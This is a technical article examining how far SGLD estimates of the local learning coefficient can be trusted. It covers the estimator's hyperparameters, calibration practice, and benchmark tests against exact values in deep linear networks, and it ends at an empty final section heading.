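# Reliability of SGLD estimates of the local learning coefficient

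## What the local learning coefficient is and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, describes the loss of a statistical model near one setting of its parameters. For a neural network, the parameters are the weights, and the loss is the average error that training reduces. The setting, written w\*, is usually the one where training stopped. The LLC is low when many ways of moving the weights away from w\* leave the loss almost unchanged, and high when nearly every move raises it. It comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed as a theory of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which different parameters can produce exactly the same behaviour.

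Watanabe's learning coefficient describes a model as a whole. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Edmund Lau, Zach Furman, George Wang, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei made the version for a single w\* explicit and proposed a way to estimate it in networks with millions of weights. They first released the paper as a preprint, then published it in 2025 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics.

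Researchers mostly use the estimate to track how a network changes during training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes it at saved checkpoints of a language model with about three million weights, and divides training into stages at the points where the estimate levels off. Most stages coincided with a recognisable change in the model, such as learning common word pairs early on or, later, forming circuits that continue patterns from earlier in the text.

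### Volume scaling

Take a ball around w\*, small enough that nothing inside it has a lower loss than w\* itself. Fix a tolerance δ and measure the volume V(δ) of the weights in the ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w\* by less than δ. This volume shrinks as δ does, and the LLC is the exponent that says how fast:

V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (log 1/δ)^(k−1) as δ → 0

Here c is a constant and k is a whole number called the multiplicity. When k = 1, the logarithm drops out and the volume is proportional to δ^λ. The loss in this definition is the population loss L, which is the average over all the data the source could produce, not the loss on a training set.

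Two examples that Lau and colleagues use, each a loss with two weights, show what the exponent does. For L = w₁² + w₂², the weights within tolerance δ form a disc of radius √δ and area πδ, so λ = 1. For L = w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is zero along both axes, so the low-loss region is a cross. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the cross has area 8δ^(1/4) − 4δ^(1/2). The first term dominates as δ shrinks, so λ = 1/4. Cutting δ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ shrinks the disc to one ten-thousandth of its area, but the cross only to about a tenth.

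The disc is a case of a general rule. At an ordinary, nondegenerate minimum in d dimensions, the loss rises quadratically in every direction. For the loss to stay within δ of its minimum, each of the d coordinates must stay within a distance proportional to √δ, so the volume scales as δ^(d/2). This gives λ = d/2, half the number of weights. The steepness of the bowl changes c but not the exponent, so a wide quadratic bowl and a narrow one have the same λ. This is easy to miss because people often loosely describe the LLC as a measure of how "broad" or "flat" a minimum is.

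Degeneracy lowers λ. A minimum is degenerate when, in some directions, the loss does not rise at all or rises more slowly than a quadratic. Hoogland and colleagues show that when the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per weight, λ is the sum of their contributions. A quadratic direction contributes 1/2, a quartic one 1/4, and a direction that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The loss w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ therefore has λ = 1, whereas a nondegenerate minimum in three dimensions has λ = 3/2. Second derivatives alone do not determine λ. They are all zero at the origin for both w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴, but λ is 1/2 for the first loss and 1/4 for the second.

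Neural networks have many directions of this kind, which is why their coefficients fall below d/2. For example, Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that if one column of a weight matrix is all zeros, the matching row of the preceding matrix can take any values without changing the output. In very small networks, the exact coefficient can sometimes be found by counting. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* for a network that passes six inputs through a two-dimensional bottleneck. An arrangement that represents five of the inputs has λ = 7, and one that represents all six has λ = 8.5. Representing the sixth input constrains two weights and one bias that were previously free, and each adds 1/2 to λ.

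Counting stops working when the flat directions cross or bend into one another, as they do in w₁²w₂⁴. The general method for finding the exact value is then an algebraic change of variables called resolution of singularities, which is hard to carry out. An algorithm that returns the exact local value for any polynomial loss in two weights appeared only in 2026, in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* by Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara. For more than two weights, mathematicians have exact values only for certain families, such as deep linear networks, which have several layers with no nonlinearity between them. In other cases, the coefficient has to be estimated.

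### The estimator

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space of a million dimensions, so the estimator uses the average loss of randomly sampled weights, which also depends on the exponent λ and is much easier to compute.

Suppose we could draw weights near w\* with probability proportional to exp(−nβ(L(w) − L(w\*))), where for now nβ is any large positive number. If V(δ) is proportional to δ^λ, then the amount of weight space with excess loss close to δ is proportional to δ^(λ−1). The excess loss of a sampled set of weights therefore has a density proportional to δ^(λ−1) · exp(−nβδ). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ.

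The estimate of Lau and colleagues, written λ̂, is this calculation with ingredients that a computer can supply:

λ̂ = nβ [ average of L_n(w) over the sampled w − L_n(w\*) ]

The samples come from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w\*‖² )

In these formulas, n is the number of examples in the dataset and L_n is the average loss on them. The inverse temperature β sets how much weight the loss carries in the sampled distribution, so a higher β concentrates the samples more tightly in low-loss regions. The localization strength γ sets how strongly the second term pulls the samples back towards w\*, and ‖w − w\*‖ is the Euclidean distance between w and w\*. As Hoogland and colleagues point out, β always appears multiplied by n, so the product nβ is effectively a single setting.

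Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n, following Watanabe's theory. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 720.

That leaves the sampling. Standard methods need the gradient of the loss over the whole dataset at every step, which is far too expensive for a modern network. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011. It starts at w = w\* and repeats one update:

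w ← w + (ε/2) [ γ(w\* − w) − nβ ∇L_B(w) ] + η

B is a minibatch, a small random portion of the dataset that changes at each step, and ∇L_B(w) is the gradient of the average loss on it. The noise η is Gaussian with variance ε, drawn anew for every weight at every step. The step size ε scales both the bracketed term and the noise. Inside the bracket, γ(w\* − w) pulls the weights back toward the starting point, and −nβ∇L_B(w) moves them toward lower loss. Without the noise and the pull, the update would be ordinary gradient descent.

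One run of the sampler is a chain, and the record of the loss at each step is its loss trace. Because the chain starts at or near the bottom of a basin, its loss rises before settling around a typical value. The user discards this early part, the burn-in, and averages the loss over the remaining steps, often across several chains. Lau and colleagues reuse the minibatch loss already computed for the gradient step instead of evaluating L_n at each sample, so each sample takes roughly as much computation as one step of training.

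### What separates the estimate from the definition

The local learning coefficient is defined using a population loss, a ball with a sharp boundary, a limit and a true minimum. The computation replaces all four through five substitutions, which also introduce the estimator's settings.

1. The training loss L_n replaces the population loss L, both in the sampled distribution and in the final subtraction. The size of the dataset matters here, but none of the sampler's settings does.

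2. A Gaussian pull replaces the ball, and this is where γ enters. A ball has an edge and leaves everything inside it alone, whereas the pull has no edge and acts at every distance. Lau and colleagues prove that the distribution with the pull has a well-defined coefficient of its own. That this coefficient equals the LLC, under suitable conditions on γ, they only conjecture. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, use the same pull and acknowledge that it departs from the theory, which assumes a bounded region.

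3. A finite dataset and a finite nβ replace the limit. The definition lets δ go to zero, but the samples sit at an excess loss of around λ/(nβ), which is small without being zero. One might think of simply making nβ as large as possible. The trouble is that at β = 1 the typical excess loss would be about λ/n, and the accidental differences between L_n and L are of comparable size there. Setting β = 1/log n lifts the samples above that noise by a factor of log n, and still lets the excess loss go to zero as the dataset grows. Watanabe proved that with β proportional to 1/log n the estimate is unbiased in the limit of infinite data, given exact sampling within a bounded region. For finite n, an expansion that Lau and colleagues give implies a leftover random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)). With λ = 1,000 and a million examples this is about 6, so for large networks it is probably the least of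 the worries.

4. SGLD samples replace exact averages. The step size ε enters here, as do the minibatch size, the number and length of the chains, and the burn-in. SGLD follows a continuous random process in discrete jumps, and only the continuous process has the right distribution. For ordinary, well-behaved losses there are theorems that bound the resulting error. Hitchcock and Hoogland went through them and found that they generally require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance, or something similar. A deep linear network with N layers already breaks this condition, since its loss is a polynomial of degree 2N. So there is no guarantee that the chain converges to the distribution in the formula, even for the simplest deep networks.

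5. Trained weights replace a true minimum. Strictly speaking, λ exists only where w\* is a local minimum of the population loss, and the theory behind the estimator also asks that no equally good weights nearby be more degenerate. Training delivers at best an approximate minimum of L_n, found with the same data that the estimator then uses again. Checkpoints from the middle of a run are usually not minima of anything. The chain can then wander off to weights with a lower loss than w\*, and λ̂ can come out negative, which no true λ can be. This substitution brings no new setting with it, but it puts an extra burden on γ, which has to hold the chain in place. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training once γ was strong enough, and they call it an open problem to explain in theory why this works.

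It is not obvious that the estimate is still meaningful after these substitutions. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, a 2024 podcast interview, Murfet recalls having been "extremely pessimistic" about ever estimating the coefficient in a network with a hundred million weights. This was because of the fourth substitution, since Murfet doubts that anyone will ever accurately know the full distribution of plausible weights for a large network. But Murfet suggests that the LLC may depend only on fairly robust features of that distribution, which even a crude sampler can reproduce.

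## How the sampler's settings change the estimate

A model with a single weight already shows what each setting does, because there the sampler's average can be worked out on paper. Take the loss L = hw²/2, with its minimum at w\* = 0. The number h is the curvature, and the true value is λ = 1/2 whatever h is. Suppose the sampler uses the full gradient at every step. The SGLD update then becomes

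w ← (1 − εa/2) w + η, with a = nβh + γ

Each step multiplies the variance of w by (1 − εa/2)² and adds ε. The variance stops changing when it reaches 1/[a(1 − εa/4)]. The average loss is h/2 times this variance, and multiplying by nβ gives the estimate on which the chain settles:

λ̂ = ½ · [nβh/a] / (1 − εa/4)

The bracket holds the effect of the localization strength γ, and it is always below 1. The denominator holds the effect of the step size ε, and it always pushes the estimate up. With h = 1 and nβ = 30, the formula gives these values:

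| γ | ε | λ̂ (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | close to 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | above 0.133 | the chain diverges |
| 100 | close to 0 | 0.115 |

The formula describes the chain after it has settled. After t steps, the variance has moved a fraction 1 − (1 − εa/2)^(2t) of the way to its final value. At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, the variance in the direction with h = 1 gets 95% of the way in about ten steps. In a flatter direction with h = 0.01, it gets only about 46% of the way in 200 steps and needs nearly a thousand to reach 95%.

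Near an ordinary minimum, a network's loss is a sum of such terms, one for each direction, and all of them share one ε. The steepest direction limits the step size, because the chain diverges if ε exceeds 4/a there. The flattest direction then determines how long the chain must be, and this length grows with the ratio of the largest a to the smallest. One response is to rescale the step for each weight, as in the RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD that Hitchcock and Hoogland favour.

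The pull lowers the estimate more in degenerate directions. For the loss w⁴, whose true value is 1/4, exact sampling at nβ = 30 gives 0.25 when γ = 0.01 but only about 0.008 when γ = 100. That is a reduction by a factor of thirty, compared with a factor of four for a quadratic direction under the same change of γ.

### Step size

Lau and colleagues call the step size the most important setting for accuracy, and their practical advice fits the worked case. If ε is too small, the chain may not settle and the estimate comes out low. If ε is too large, numerical error pushes the estimate up, or the chain diverges and the program returns NaN ("not a number"). The upward error comes from the sampler, so a longer chain does not remove it. Chen and Murfet (2025) point out in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that physicists who simulate fields on a lattice have long known that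 Langevin steps of finite size sample a slightly different distribution from the intended one.

To detect steps that are too large, Lau and colleagues borrow a check from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA proposes a Langevin step and computes a probability of accepting it. This probability depends on how likely the new weights are compared with the old ones and how likely the sampler would be to propose the reverse move. MALA then accepts or rejects the step with that probability, which corrects the numerical error exactly. Doing this with minibatches is inefficient or ineffective, so Lau and colleagues accept every step and only record the probability, for example at one step in twenty. A low average means the steps are too large.

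The preprint recommends tuning ε until average acceptance lies between 0.9 and 0.95, but it mistakenly says to increase the step size when acceptance falls below this range. The correct adjustment is to decrease ε when acceptance is below 0.9 and to consider increasing it when acceptance is above 0.95, since larger steps would save computation. In the quadratic case with γ = 0.01, average acceptance is about 0.99 at ε = 0.01 and about 0.7 at ε = 0.1.

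A high acceptance rate does not show that the chain has run long enough, because a sampler with a very small step size has nearly every step accepted yet barely leaves w\*. Lau and colleagues instead use the loss trace, and advise adding steps until the loss stops rising. They warn that even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. The flat direction above would produce such a slope, because its contribution keeps rising slowly long after the steep directions have settled.

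### Localization strength

If γ is too small to keep the chain near its starting point and the estimate turns negative, Lau and colleagues suggest a smaller step, a shorter chain or a larger γ. However, small steps and short chains explore too little, and a large γ can outweigh the gradient of the loss, so that the samples no longer reflect the local geometry.

A stronger pull also does not always turn a negative estimate positive. Suppose the chain for the quadratic loss with h = 1 starts 0.3 away from the minimum instead of at it. At nβ = 30 with tiny steps, λ̂ is −0.85 for γ = 0.01 and still −0.44 for γ = 100. The pull can keep a chain from reaching a lower-loss basin some distance away, but it helps less when w\* itself is on a slope.

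With a very strong pull, the estimate mostly measures curvature. The bracket in the formula is then close to nβh/γ, so each quadratic direction contributes in proportion to its h, although its true contribution is 1/2 regardless of h. As a result, the estimates can rank two directions in the wrong order. At nβ = 30 and γ = 100, a quadratic direction with h = 0.01 gives 0.0015 and the quartic direction gives 0.008, yet the quadratic direction's true value is twice the quartic's. So we can't assume that too strong a pull shrinks all estimates by a common factor.

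For chains that escape or blow up, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, then lowering ε and lengthening the chain until the trace is flat again. That range for γ makes sense only with their choice of nβ. The pull halves the contribution of a quadratic direction with curvature h when nβh = γ. With a million examples and nβ at 72,000, a γ of 10 reduces contributions by half or more only in directions with curvature of about 0.00014 or less. At nβ = 30, the same γ does this in all directions with curvature up to 0.33.

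Theory offers no better guide to choosing γ. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the coefficient with the Gaussian pull equals the LLC, but they leave the exact conditions to future work and say only that their experiments so far agree with it. Even if the conjecture holds, a particular estimate can be far off, as the quadratic case shows. For any fixed γ, the fraction nβh/(nβh + γ) tends to 1 as nβ grows, so the pull has no effect in the limit. At a finite nβ, its effect depends on the curvatures, which nobody knows in advance.

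### Inverse temperature

For a purely quadratic loss without a pull, nβ cancels out of the formula, but it affects the estimate when the loss has different shapes at different scales. The loss 0.05w² + w⁴ has a true coefficient of 1/2 because the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero, while the quartic term dominates farther out. With exact sampling and no pull, the estimate is 0.50 at nβ = 72,000 but 0.29 at nβ = 30, where the quartic term supplies most of the average loss.

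This is a reason to use a large nβ, which the theoretical choice β = 1/log n gives. But Hoogland and colleagues explain that a larger n requires a smaller ε to keep the sampler's update stable, and that the gradient term eventually dominates the injected noise. The sampler then needs larger batches and longer chains. Hoogland and colleagues replace n/log n with m/log m, where m is the minibatch size.

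A short calculation shows why the batch size is a natural yardstick. A minibatch gradient differs from the full gradient by a random error with variance σ²/m, where σ² measures how much the gradient varies between examples. In the quadratic case, if σ² is constant, this error multiplies the estimate by

1 + ε(nβ)²σ²/(4m)

For the sampler to remain stable, ε must shrink in proportion to 1/(nβ). Even then, the second term grows in proportion to nβ/m, so a large nβ with small batches inflates the estimate unless ε shrinks much further. Keeping nβ proportional to m stops this growth.

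For their two-layer language model, m was 100, so nβ was about 21.7 instead of the 72,000 that a million examples would give. Since λ̂ is nβ times the average rise in loss, an estimate of 20 at this setting means that the sampled networks have a loss almost one unit higher than the original, which makes them much worse language models. Chen and Murfet defend other temperatures by citing a theorem of Watanabe's that covers β = β₀/log n for any constant β₀. But the theorem describes the limit of infinite data. It doesn't guarantee that a million examples are enough for the result to hold approximately at β₀ = 0.0003, the value that corresponds to nβ = 21.7.

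Chen and Murfet also propose a different reading, on which temperature sets how fine a structure in the data the estimate can register. They split the distribution of text into patterns, called modes, ordered by strength. A common word pair is a strong mode and a rare one is weak. Dropping the weak modes leaves a simplified distribution. They then compare two chains with the same injected noise, one using the real data and the other using the simplified data. For a constant step size and apart from small slack terms, their theorem bounds the difference between the two estimates by

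nβQA/(γ/nβ − M) + 2nβB

A and B limit how much the gradient and the loss change when the weak modes are dropped. Q bounds the slope of the loss, and M bounds its curvature. If the total is small, the estimate describes the geometry of both the simplified distribution and the real one. The bound grows with nβ, so at a higher nβ fewer modes can be dropped before the difference might show. Chen and Murfet conclude that rarer word pairs start to affect the estimate as nβ rises. The idea might also explain why estimates are stable at weights that do not minimise the population loss, since those weights could still be near a minimum for the patterns the network has already learned.

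The argument is plausible, and the example with 0.05w² + w⁴ behaves similarly, but the theorem is weaker evidence for it than it may seem, because an upper limit on a difference does not prove that the difference grows. The theorem also needs γ to exceed Mnβ. In experiments on Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights, Chen and Murfet report nβ = 10 and γ = 300, so M would have to be below 30. They found no measurements of the largest curvature in large transformers, and cite a value of about 150 for a small trained image network. When γ exceeds Mnβ, it also exceeds nβh in every direction, so the bracket in the quadratic formula is below one half and, with small steps, every quadratic direction contributes less than half of its true value. The theorem therefore applies only where the pull already distorts the estimate heavily. Chen and Murfet note that the effect of varying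 β in transformers has had little study beyond the choice of settings.

### Calibration

The right settings depend on unknown curvatures, so researchers search for settings by trial and error. Some set the step size by hand, as Chen, Lau and colleagues did for their toy model of superposition. Hoogland and colleagues recommend a more systematic search, with a step size large enough for the estimate to converge within the chain but small enough to avoid divergence. Within that range, they recommend making γ as small as possible without letting chains escape, and β as large as possible up to 1/log n. They plot the running estimate for each chain to spot explosions, slow convergence and escapes. They also test the chosen settings on earlier checkpoints, because settings that work at the end of training can diverge near its start.

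Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) document such a search in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt, and varied the number of different rules in the training data. On a small subset of runs and checkpoints, they computed the estimate over a grid of values of ε and nβ. They looked for a plateau, a range of ε over which the estimate hardly changes. Among the settings on a plateau, they chose the largest nβ, to get close to the theoretical value, and then the largest ε, to shorten the chains. They settled on nβ = 30, ε = 0.00005 and γ = 0.01, with eight chains of 4,000 steps each, and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain.

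A plateau in ε is a sensible target under the quadratic formula, because the chain has not settled at smaller values and numerical error inflates the estimate at larger ones. But the estimate can plateau in ε and still be biased by γ. With h = 1, nβ = 30 and γ = 100, the sweep would show a clean plateau at 0.115.

Carroll and colleagues checked convergence in several ways. The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares variation between chains with variation within them. The Geweke diagnostic compares the mean of the first tenth of a chain after burn-in with the mean of its last half, and values between −2 and 2 normally count as a pass. Most of their chains fell far outside this range. They judged the test too sensitive to tiny trends and instead used the percentage difference between the same two means, which was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22. They describe their settings as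 a compromise that allows fair comparison across runs, and accept that the chains for individual checkpoints may not have converged.

A small percentage drift can accompany a large error in the estimate. For example, if half of a network's directions had a curvature of 10 and the other half a curvature of 0.005, then at the settings of Carroll and colleagues the steep half would settle quickly and the flat half would hardly begin to contribute. The expected drift between the two means would be under 1%, but the estimate would be only about half of the true value. A flat trace can therefore rule out fast drift without ruling out a large group of very flat directions. Whether their transformers resemble this example is unknown.

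Calibrated settings also differ a good deal between studies. The last column below gives the quadratic formula's estimate for each set of settings, for a single direction with h = 1 once the chain has settled.

| Model | nβ | γ | ε | Steps per chain | λ̂ (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues | 21.7 | 100 | 0.001 | 200 | 0.09 |
| Regression transformers, Carroll and colleagues | 30 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 4,000 | 0.50 |
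| Pythia-6.9B, Chen and Murfet | 10 | 300 | 0.0001 or 0.00001 | 100 | 0.02 |

Hoogland and colleagues give γ as 100 in their text but 200 in their list of settings, and using 200 would lower their value to 0.05. Either way, the same direction contributes many times more to the estimate under one set of choices than under another, so raw estimates from different studies are not on a common scale.

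The most widely available software for these estimates is devinterp, a Python library from the research organisation Timaeus. *devinterp package*, part of the documentation for an earlier version, describes a built-in tool that runs the sweep over ε and β and plots the result. Even so, the library's project page, *DevInterp* (Timaeus, 2024), listed as a known issue that estimation was "more of an art than a science" and would take "some time and pain" to get working reliably. *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026), which describes version 2.0, replaces that line with a warning that "all sampling is sensitive to hyperparameters" and points to a separate guide on choosing them. Its example for language models uses nβ = 30, a step size of 0.001 and four chains of 200 draws.

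## Tests against exact values in deep linear networks

The sampler's settings can change an estimate by a large factor, and in most networks the error can't be measured because the true value is unknown. Deep linear networks (DLNs) are the main exception. A DLN multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, W_N ⋯ W₂W₁x, so it can compute only linear functions. But many different sets of matrices have the same product, so the loss has large, complicated families of minima. Mathematicians have derived the exact learning coefficients of these families.

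### Why exact values exist here

Suppose the network has to reproduce a fixed matrix B. Apart from constants, the loss is the squared difference between B and the product of the weight matrices, so the optimal weights are those whose product is B. Inserting an invertible matrix P between two layers, which turns W₂W₁ into (W₂P⁻¹)(PW₁), leaves the product unchanged. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, use changes of basis like this one to sort all weights into finitely many types. The type depends only on the ranks of the matrices and of the products of consecutive matrices. All optimal weights of one type have the same LLC, which reduces the geometric problem to counting.

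Miki Aoyagi, a mathematician at Nihon University, published the formula for the global learning coefficient in 2024. This is the smallest LLC among all the optimal weights. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates the formula and extends it to networks with biases. When all N layers have the same width d and B has rank r, the version without biases reduces to

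λ = r(2d − r)/2 + [ (N+1)(d − r)² + a(N − a) ] / (4N)

where a is the remainder when d − r is divided by N. For ten layers of width 100 and a B of rank 50, this gives λ = 4,437.5. The network has 100,000 weights, so a nondegenerate minimum would have λ = 50,000.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found that the learning coefficient of a deep linear network is half the codimension of the set of optimal weights. The codimension is the number of independent conditions that weights must meet to be optimal. For other models, half the codimension is only an upper limit on the coefficient.

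Few exact values are known outside this family. Aoyagi lists restricted Boltzmann machines, naive Bayes networks and some tree-shaped models, and adds networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. According to Aoyagi, exact values are hard to derive partly because the singularities of learning models are not isolated points, and partly because algebraic geometers have mostly studied these coefficients over the complex numbers, where the values can differ. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions. The bound matches the known exact values when the network has a single input, but can be too high when it has more. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient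 at Scale*, had no exact values for deep nonlinear networks to compare with, so they chose DLNs as the closest substitute.

### The original test

Furman and Lau ran the first large comparison of estimates with exact values, and Lau and colleagues included it in the later version of their paper. Before that comparison, the estimator had recovered known values only in toy models with two weights.

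The test used random DLNs in six size groups. The researchers drew every weight from a standard Gaussian, then cut the rank of each matrix to a random value with probability one half. They drew inputs uniformly between −10 and 10 and used the network's outputs as targets, without adding noise. They set γ to 1, β to 1/log n and the batch size to 500, and kept only the last 10% of each chain.

| Weights (approx.) | Hidden layers | Widths | Examples, n | ε | Steps | Runs reported |
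|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 10⁵ | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 10⁵ | 5×10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 10⁶ | 1×10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 10⁶ | 5×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 10⁶ | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 10⁶ | 2×10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

Lau and colleagues tuned a single step size ε for each group of networks. Larger networks needed smaller steps for stability, and therefore more steps. The number of runs depended on the available computing power, and some runs are missing because their chains diverged. The MALA acceptance probability varied widely within groups, with a tail of low values, so a single step size evidently did not suit every network in a group.

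The estimates were close to the theoretical values across the full range of network sizes. They stayed close when Lau and colleagues started the sampler from weights found by 50,000 steps of ordinary training instead of from an exact minimum. Using the same data twice did not visibly reduce their accuracy either.

This is a good result for such a crude sampler, though the test was easier than ordinary use in some ways. Because the targets contained no noise, the true weights exactly minimised both the training loss and the population loss. Lau and colleagues also followed calibration advice that came largely from their experience with DLNs, so the test does not show how well the advice works on other kinds of model.

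### Global and local values

The comparison is also inexact, as Hitchcock and Hoogland point out. Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, but the sampler started from a randomly generated optimum, where the LLC can be higher. The theoretical value was therefore only a lower bound on the LLC that the sampler was meant to estimate. Lau and colleagues had noted this distinction and did not expect the LLC to differ much between the optima of a DLN, but they wrote that they were not certain.

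Two layers of width 2 are enough to show a difference. Let B be zero, so that the optimal weights are all pairs of 2×2 matrices with W₂W₁ = 0. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list three families of solutions:

- W₂ = 0, with W₁ free. This sets four weights to zero, so the codimension is 4.
- W₁ = 0, with W₂ free. The codimension is again 4.
- Both matrices have rank at most 1, and W₂ sends everything that W₁ can output to zero. Reducing W₁ to rank 1 takes one condition, and making W₂ vanish on its output takes two more, so the codimension is 3.

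At a point where W₂ = 0 and W₁ is invertible, the product stays at zero only if W₂ does. The loss therefore rises quadratically in the four entries of W₂ and is flat in the four entries of W₁, so the LLC is 4 × 1/2 = 2. At the origin, where both matrices are zero, all three families meet. The family with the smallest codimension fills the most volume at low loss and sets the exponent, so the LLC is 3/2. Aoyagi's formula also gives 3/2, because it gives the minimum LLC over all zero-loss points.

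At the first point, the original comparison would make a sampler's correct estimate of 2 look a third too high and an incorrect estimate of 3/2 look exact.

The gap between the local and global values depends on the ranks of B and the layers. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi prove that the set of optimal weights is smooth when B has the highest rank that the widths allow, in which case the two values agree everywhere. They can differ in the ten-layer network of width 100, where B has rank 50. If one layer has rank 50 and the other nine are invertible, those nine determine all 10,000 entries of the tenth, so the LLC is 5,000, about 13% above the global value of 4,437.5. If more layers lose rank while B stays the same, the local value either falls towards the global one or does not change.

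Differences of this size are hard to see in the main plot of the original test, which has logarithmic axes. The test is strong evidence that SGLD estimates the scale of λ correctly over a huge range of network sizes, but it cannot show whether the estimates are off by about ten percent.

### The benchmark with exact local values

Hitchcock and Hoogland closed this gap by constructing optimal weights whose LLC they could compute. They started with matrices of zeros and ones, which make the ranks of all the partial products easy to see. They then applied random changes of basis, mild enough to keep the weights numerically stable. The resulting matrices look like ordinary weights but have the same LLC as the original ones.

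They built two kinds of weights in this way. At "special" weights, every layer has the same rank as B and loses the same directions, as at the origin of the 2×2 example. These are the most degenerate optima, so the local value equals the global one and Aoyagi's formula applies. At "generic" weights, each layer gets a random rank, which usually makes the point less degenerate. To find the LLC there, a program has to list every maximal family of solutions that passes through the point and take half the smallest codimension. The number of families grows so quickly that Hitchcock and Hoogland could do this only for networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, compared with about 100 million for special weights.

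They compared five samplers:

- plain SGLD;
- RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which takes smaller steps in weights whose recent gradients have been large;
- AdamSGLD, which also replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones;
- SGHMC, which gives the weights momentum and applies friction to it;
- SGNHT, which adjusts that friction as it runs.

Hitchcock and Hoogland ran each sampler on 100 random problems, with one chain of 50,000 steps per problem. They again discarded the first 90% of each chain and used γ = 1, β = 1/log n, a million examples and batches of 500.

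**Step size at special weights.** Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was near zero. For plain SGLD, a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. A diverged chain gives no estimate, so the average error covers only the chains that didn't diverge. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000.

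The two adaptive samplers fail differently when the steps are too large. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD gives estimates far above half the number of weights, the upper bound on the true λ, and its loss trace shows large spikes. AdamSGLD's estimates get worse gradually, and its traces look normal. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the abrupt failure an advantage because users can notice it without knowing the true value.

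To compare special and generic weights fairly, Hitchcock and Hoogland used small networks of the same sizes for both and gave each sampler the step size that had proved most accurate.

| Sampler | Special weights | Generic weights |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, with high variance | Accurate |
| RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD | Roughly right, perhaps slightly high | Too high, with low variance |
| AdamSGLD | Roughly right, perhaps slightly high | Too high, with low variance |
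| SGHMC | Accurate | Accurate and more precise |
| SGNHT | Accurate | Accurate and more precise |

Raising the step size did little to fix SGLD's underestimates and mainly caused more chains to fail. One plausible reason is that many directions at special weights are flat to second order, and the chain explores these slowly. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates of the two adaptive samplers.

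SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in these small networks, but the adaptive samplers did better than them at special weights in larger networks. Nobody knows which sampler is best at generic weights in a large network, which may be the more relevant case for a trained model.

The SGLD results fit the original test quite well, because the random weights there were mostly generic and SGLD is accurate at generic weights. But the step sizes in the small-network comparison were chosen using the known exact values. Someone working with an ordinary network has only indirect signs for choosing a step size, such as loss traces and plateaus, so these errors are closer to a best case than to what a typical user should expect.

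Instead of cancelling, the errors also make the estimated difference between a special and a generic point too large. SGLD's estimates are too low where the minimum is more degenerate, and the adaptive samplers' estimates are too high where the minimum is less degenerate. If the same happens during training, the estimates could show the right direction of change but exaggerate its size.

**Ranking.** Many applications need only the order of the estimates, such as checking whether λ rose between two checkpoints. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore measured how often pairs of estimates had the same order as the true values. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD ranked networks well over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers, at least in the larger models. They also ranked networks correctly at some step sizes too small for accurate estimates, so a sampler that has not fully converged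 can still be useful for comparison.

Ranking these networks was easier than ranking checkpoints, though. In the group with 10 million weights, widths ran from 500 to 2,000. At a fixed ratio of rank to width, λ grows roughly with the square of the width, so true values within the group could differ by a factor of about 16 from width alone. The values for two checkpoints of one network may differ by a few percent, and a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a sampler can rank them correctly.

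### The missing convergence guarantee

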